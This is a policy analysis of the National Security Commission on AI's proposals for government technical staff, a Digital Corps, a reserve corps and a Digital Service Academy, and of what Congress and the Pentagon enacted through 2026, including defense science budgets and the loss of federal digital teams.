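For fiscal year 2027, the share of the defense budget going to science and technology depends on how that budget is defined. Beaver (2026) points out in *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* that the White House budget office, the Pentagon and Congress each define it differently. The Department of War (2026) requested $1,450 billion, of which $350 billion would come from mandatory funding, outside the yearly appropriations acts. Science and technology would receive $25.7 billion, or 1.8 percent. Excluding mandatory money from both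 figures gives 2.3 percent. The request would raise science and technology spending by more than a third from its 2025 level but still miss the target by a wide margin, because the rest of the budget is growing too. The Army's share of the science and technology money would fall to $2.9 billion from about $4 billion the year before.

The $8 billion target is harder to judge because the research budget does not include a total for AI, and adding up the programs with AI in their names would not give a reliable one. For example, the Army had three such research lines, worth $68 million together in fiscal year 2026, and requested nothing for any of them in 2027. It may have stopped the work or moved it into programs with other names, such as those for drones.

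The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. That is more than half of NSCAI's target for research and development, but it doesn't count toward the target because the Pentagon classes it as procurement.

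## Technical staff inside government and the Digital Service Academy

An agency with flexible funding and quick contracts still has to know what to buy. In chapter 6 of its final report, *Technical Talent in Government*, NSCAI said it was "not persuaded" that the government should manage projects and data and "outsource all development" to companies. In its January 2021 draft, NSCAI said it had heard this view from leaders who doubted that the government could hire or train its own AI experts, but never from industry.

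### The informed-buyer argument

The commission's case runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge an AI product, an agency needs people who understand the underlying technology.
2. An agency that relies only on contractors for digital expertise loses that understanding.
3. Contractors cannot fill the gap, because they earn their fees by fulfilling the contract and have little reason to tell the agency that its requirements are badly thought out.
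4. Such an agency therefore cannot make good purchasing decisions independently of its contractors, which puts national security at risk.

Suppose the Air Force unit is choosing between two companies' models for marking vehicles in drone footage. Company A says its model finds 95 percent of vehicles, and company B claims 88 percent. An official with no technical help would probably choose A. A competent evaluator would ask what footage the companies had used, then test both models on the unit's own video that neither company had seen.

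Say this video contains 1,000 vehicles. A's model finds 850 of them but also marks 600 objects that are not vehicles. B's model finds 800 and makes only 50 false marks. B's model probably saves analysts more time if they have to check every mark, but A's may be worth the extra work if missing a single truck could get people killed.

Evaluators can make this comparison without building a model, but they need statistics, accurately labeled footage and a good understanding of the analysts' work. Expert evaluators are therefore enough for choosing between finished products. This does not conflict with the commission's argument, which is against relying "solely" on contractors, because an agency with ten good evaluators and no developers still has its own experts to judge what contractors offer.

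Developers become more useful after the purchase. If company B asks for $1.5 million and six months to make its model recognize boats, someone who has retrained similar models can tell whether the price is fair and whether the unit could do the work itself. Evaluators who never build anything may also fall behind in a field that changes every few months. These are good reasons to employ some developers, but how many is still an open question.

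The Atlantic Council commission that wanted the Pentagon to buy commercial software by default concluded in 2025 that the military needed a "software literate" workforce that could question contractors well, rather than large numbers of coders, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. According to Axios' *The Pentagon's software-hardware tug of war* (2025), the commission proposed recruiting dozens of software specialists and spreading them among operational commands, budget offices and other parts of the department. NSCAI wanted hundreds of new technologists a year from its proposed academy alone. Both commissions thought that a buyer needs its own experts, but NSCAI expected the government to build much more of its own software.

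### The staffing proposals

NSCAI made several proposals with similar names:

| Proposal | Who would take part | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Corps | Full-time technologists, in a separate corps at each agency | Spend a career in technical work, with their own rules for training and promotion |
| National Reserve Digital Corps | Civilians with other jobs | Advise, teach or write software for the government at least 38 days a year |
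| New career fields | Civil servants and service members | Hold jobs that the government formally recognizes as software development, data science or AI |
| Command software teams | Developers at each combatant command | Find, adapt and deploy AI for that command's units |
| JAIC as "AI Accelerator" | JAIC's central staff | Build applications that several commands need, and supply shared tools |

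The commission modeled the Digital Corps on the Army Medical Corps. Army surgeons can be promoted without commanding infantry, and the commission wanted programmers to be able to advance without leaving their field. Each agency's corps would hire, train and assign its members, while the agency would decide what they worked on.

A new career field is a smaller change. It gives an agency a formal job title and a technical route to promotion, but nobody to manage those careers. The government made more progress on this. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for federal civilian jobs, created a data science job series in December 2021, and the Army announced an AI career field for officers in December 2025. The General Services Administration, which provides services to other agencies, started a "U.S. Digital Corps" in 2021. Despite its name, this was a two-year fellowship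 for people early in their careers.

NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations*, the July 2020 memorandum, contains the most detailed plan for the reserve corps. The 38-day figure came from the military reserves, whose members typically serve a weekend a month and two weeks a year. The White House budget office would oversee groups of reservists, each led by a full-time official who recruited its members. In the commission's example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needs a better database and staff who can manage data. Four reservists spend 14 days updating the database, two others spend ten days designing and teaching a course, and the agency pays for their time.

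Reservists would have the same job protection as military reservists and could receive up to $50,000 for training or student loans. The commission estimated the initial cost at $16 million over two years.

One weakness of the plan as a way to make agencies better buyers was that a reservist's regular employer might be selling software to the agency the reservist advised. NSCAI left it to reservists to identify such conflicts and step aside, which is a weak safeguard when the agency lacks the expertise to notice biased advice.

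The Pentagon moved quickly to give the commands technical help. In June 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced an initiative to send data teams, and then visiting AI experts, to all 11 combatant commands. The teams' first task was to catalog and connect each command's data, which AI tools would need. This was narrower than the software development NSCAI had described. When CDAO replaced JAIC, it also took in the Defense Digital Service, a small team of engineers the Pentagon had set up in 2015.

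### A university for civil servants

The commission thought the government could not meet its needs by recruiting alone. In 2020 American employers had more than 430,000 open computer science jobs, while universities produced only 71,000 new computer scientists a year. An academy would do little for the national shortage, since many of its students would have studied a technical subject anyway. Its main benefit would be to commit those students to government work.

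The U.S. Digital Service Academy would be an accredited, degree-granting university run by a new independent federal agency. The government and private donors would fund it. Officials from several agencies would decide what skills the government needed, with advice from technology leaders in companies and universities. The commission modeled the academy on the five military service academies, but its graduates would be civilians and work throughout the federal government.

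Students would pay nothing for tuition, room or board. They could major in subjects such as AI, cybersecurity, robotics or computational biology, and combine these with ethics or history. They would spend the summers after their first and third years at private companies, and the summer after their second year at two government agencies. They would commit to five years of government service by attending the first day of class in their third year. In their final year they would rank the agencies and career fields they preferred, and the academy would match those preferences with the government's needs. Graduates would start at GS-7, a junior grade on the main federal pay scale, and could rise quickly to GS-11.

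The July 2020 plan called for $40 million over two years for administration, plus an unspecified amount for land and construction. During those years the new agency would find a site, recruit faculty and begin seeking accreditation. The first 500 students would start in the third year and graduate in the sixth or seventh. If Congress had approved the academy in December 2021, its first graduates would have started work in about 2027 or 2028, too late to help the Pentagon become AI-ready by 2025.

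### The GAO roundtable

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on personnel, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to gather views on a digital service academy. GAO held a half-day online roundtable on October 13, 2021. GAO's *Digital Services* (2021) lists 15 participants, including 12 federal officials and three people from a university and two nonprofits. None worked for the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, so their experience is only indirect evidence about the organizations that most concerned NSCAI.

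The participants wanted people with skills in AI, cybersecurity, cloud services and application development. They also wanted staff who understood government well enough to negotiate an agreement to share data between agencies. One participant said data management jobs were especially hard to fill.

Some of the participants' comments conflicted with the academy's design. They said graduates with master's degrees might suit agencies better than those with bachelor's degrees, because agencies needed people who could lead projects. They suggested a combined program of four to five years. Two participants said the lowest grade for digital staff was already GS-9, so academy graduates would have started below the existing minimum.

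One participant supported the commission's claim about contractors, saying they stick to the tasks in their contracts while federal employees can take on a broader range of work. Participants also said agencies should not outsource sensitive work such as data security and risk management.

It was less clear that agencies could absorb the graduates. One agency had more than 2,000 open positions that required digital skills. But participants said agencies at their staffing limits could not add employees even with bigger budgets, and would have to use contractors instead. One participant said it took nine months on average to bring in a new employee.

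Another agency had hired AI specialists before it had suitable technology or projects for them, and most of them left. This is a single case, but it fits the commission's view that the lack of meaningful work and modern tools deters technologists more than low pay does. An academy would not have solved that problem and might have made it more visible by sending new graduates to offices that were not ready for them.

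### The case for scholarships

Existing universities already have faculty, buildings and accreditation. The government can pay for students to attend them in return for a period of service, and can change the number of scholarships each year. The Pentagon's SMART program does this for science and engineering students. It has awarded more than 5,800 scholarships, and 91 percent of recipients completed the program, according to DVIDS's *SMART Scholarship-for-Service Program Builds the DoD STEM Workforce*. NSCAI reported that CyberCorps, a similar program for cybersecurity students, placed at least 92 percent of its graduates.

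The commission wanted to add a total of 185 scholarships a year to CyberCorps and SMART, and to build the academy as well. Mignon Clyburn, a commissioner, told a House panel in September 2020 that existing programs would not bring in enough people, MeriTalk reported. In the late 2010s CyberCorps produced about 275 graduates a year and SMART about 315, of whom roughly half had studied digital subjects. The commission also argued that scholarship recipients enter government separately, without common training or a shared intention to modernize it. It pointed out that the military academies supply only 15 to 20 percent of new junior officers but an outsized share of senior leaders.

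The complaint that existing scholarship programs produced too few graduates is weak, because Congress could have fixed this by funding more scholarships. NSCAI estimated that a scholarship cost about $70,000 per student per year, so the $40 million for the academy's early administration would have paid for about 140 four-year degrees. CyberCorps and SMART together already produced roughly 435 graduates a year in digital subjects, not far below the academy's planned first class of 500.

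The commission had a stronger argument about culture, which scholarships do little to create. Even so, the digital academy's graduates might have needed decades to gain influence comparable to that of military academy graduates in the Army. A new Army officer joins an organization that earlier academy graduates help to run, while the digital academy's graduates would have scattered across dozens of agencies and worked mostly for managers who had trained elsewhere.

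### What Congress enacted

Section 909 of the fiscal year 2022 NDAA required the Secretary of Defense to designate a chief digital recruiting officer. The officer would identify gaps in the Pentagon's civilian digital skills, recruit from universities and companies, offer bonuses, and help train personnel staff in faster ways to hire. This was consistent with the commission's finding that agencies already had enough legal authority to hire technologists. The commission had wanted recruiting offices throughout the government and the military services, but Congress required only one officer, for the Pentagon.

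The reserve corps fared worse, although FedScoop reported in March 2021 that lawmakers already supported the idea. Representatives Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill that year to create a corps whose members would work 30 days a year for three years. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

Senators also proposed a four-year pilot of a civilian reserve for Cyber Command, with up to 50 temporary appointees. The final act replaced the pilot with a study of whether such a reserve was feasible and advisable (Kamarck and Theohary 2023, *FY2023 NDAA*). The Army tried something similar in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives, including ones from Meta and Palantir, as part-time officers.

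The academy became a scholarship program. Gillibrand had secured a study of its feasibility in the fiscal year 2022 act, but by December 2022 she had given up the plan for a new university, according to Government Executive's *Gillibrand Ditches Military-Services Style Cyber Academy Idea for DOD Scholarship Program* (2022). Section 1535 of the fiscal year 2023 NDAA instead created the DoD Cyber and Digital Service Academy. IEEE-USA InSight, an engineering society's publication, traced it to NSCAI's recommendation, but the two have little in common:

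| | NSCAI's academy | The program Congress created |
|---|---|---|
| Place of study | A new federal university | Existing colleges and universities |
| Subjects | A wide range of sciences, engineering and design | Cyber and digital subjects, including AI |
| Employer after graduation | Any federal agency | The Defense Department |
| Service owed | Five years | Usually one year for each year of funding |
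| Support for students | Free tuition, room and board | Tuition, fees, books, a laptop and a stipend |
| Size | 500 students in the first class | 50 scholars at the 2025 boot camp |
| Funding | $40 million over two years, before land and construction | $20 million |

The program built on a Pentagon scholarship that dates to the fiscal year 2001 NDAA, according to George Mason University. Undergraduates now receive $29,000 a year for living costs and graduate students $34,000. Recipients who do not complete their service must repay the scholarship, according to Capitol Technology University. Congress later dropped "Digital" from the name, which is now "Department of Defense Cyber Service Academy" in the law on govinfo, the federal archive. The covered subjects still include AI and machine learning.

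The funding figure comes from GrantExec, a grants database. Some of the money helps universities improve their cyber programs, so dividing it by the number of students would overstate the cost of a scholarship. The number of students is also approximate. MilitarySpot's *Cyber Scholars Defend the Nation's Digital Frontlines* (2025) reported that 50 attended the two-day boot camp in July 2025. Grantable, another database, lists 75 expected awards for the 2026–27 academic year, but these may be grants to universities.

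The boot camp is the program's nearest equivalent to the common training NSCAI wanted. The Department of War (2026) scheduled it for four days in July 2026 to introduce new scholars to one another and to the agencies that would employ them. The program also pays for current military and civilian staff to improve their cybersecurity skills, which may help the Pentagon keep them.

### Losses and new hiring in 2025 and 2026

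The government lost some of its best-known technical teams in 2025. In January President Trump turned the U.S. Digital Service, a group of engineers who helped agencies repair their systems, into the U.S. DOGE Service, which housed his cost-cutting initiative. In February the new service dismissed dozens of the original staff, and 21 others resigned in protest. On March 1 the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of about 90 that built software for other agencies and advised them on buying it. Nearly all of the Defense Digital Service's staff decided to resign that spring.

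These teams were tiny in a federal civilian workforce of more than two million, but they mattered more than their size suggests because they could work on troubled projects anywhere in the government or, in the Defense Digital Service's case, the Pentagon. NSCAI had named the U.S. Digital Service as one of the few places in government with an excellent digital workforce. The departures from the Defense Digital Service came about two months before the Pentagon signed its agreement with OpenAI. CDAO still had other technical staff, but the Pentagon had fewer independent engineers to consult just as it began buying from the leading AI developers.

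OPM announced a hiring program, the U.S. Tech Force, in December 2025. OPM planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists, most early in their careers, for two-year terms at agencies across the government, and to have the first group start by the end of March 2026. Technology companies would help with training and consider participants for jobs afterward.

At full size, the Tech Force would far outnumber the three teams the government had lost. OPM expected to pay Tech Force members roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year, several times the salary of a GS-7, so it evidently considered pay a bigger obstacle than NSCAI had. Higher pay should make recruiting easier, but the short terms are a disadvantage for agencies that want to become better buyers. One participant at GAO's roundtable said that employees on fixed terms had left for better-paying jobs in industry. If a Tech Force member chooses an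 AI system for an agency and then leaves, the agency might have nobody who remembers the reasons when the contract comes up for renewal.
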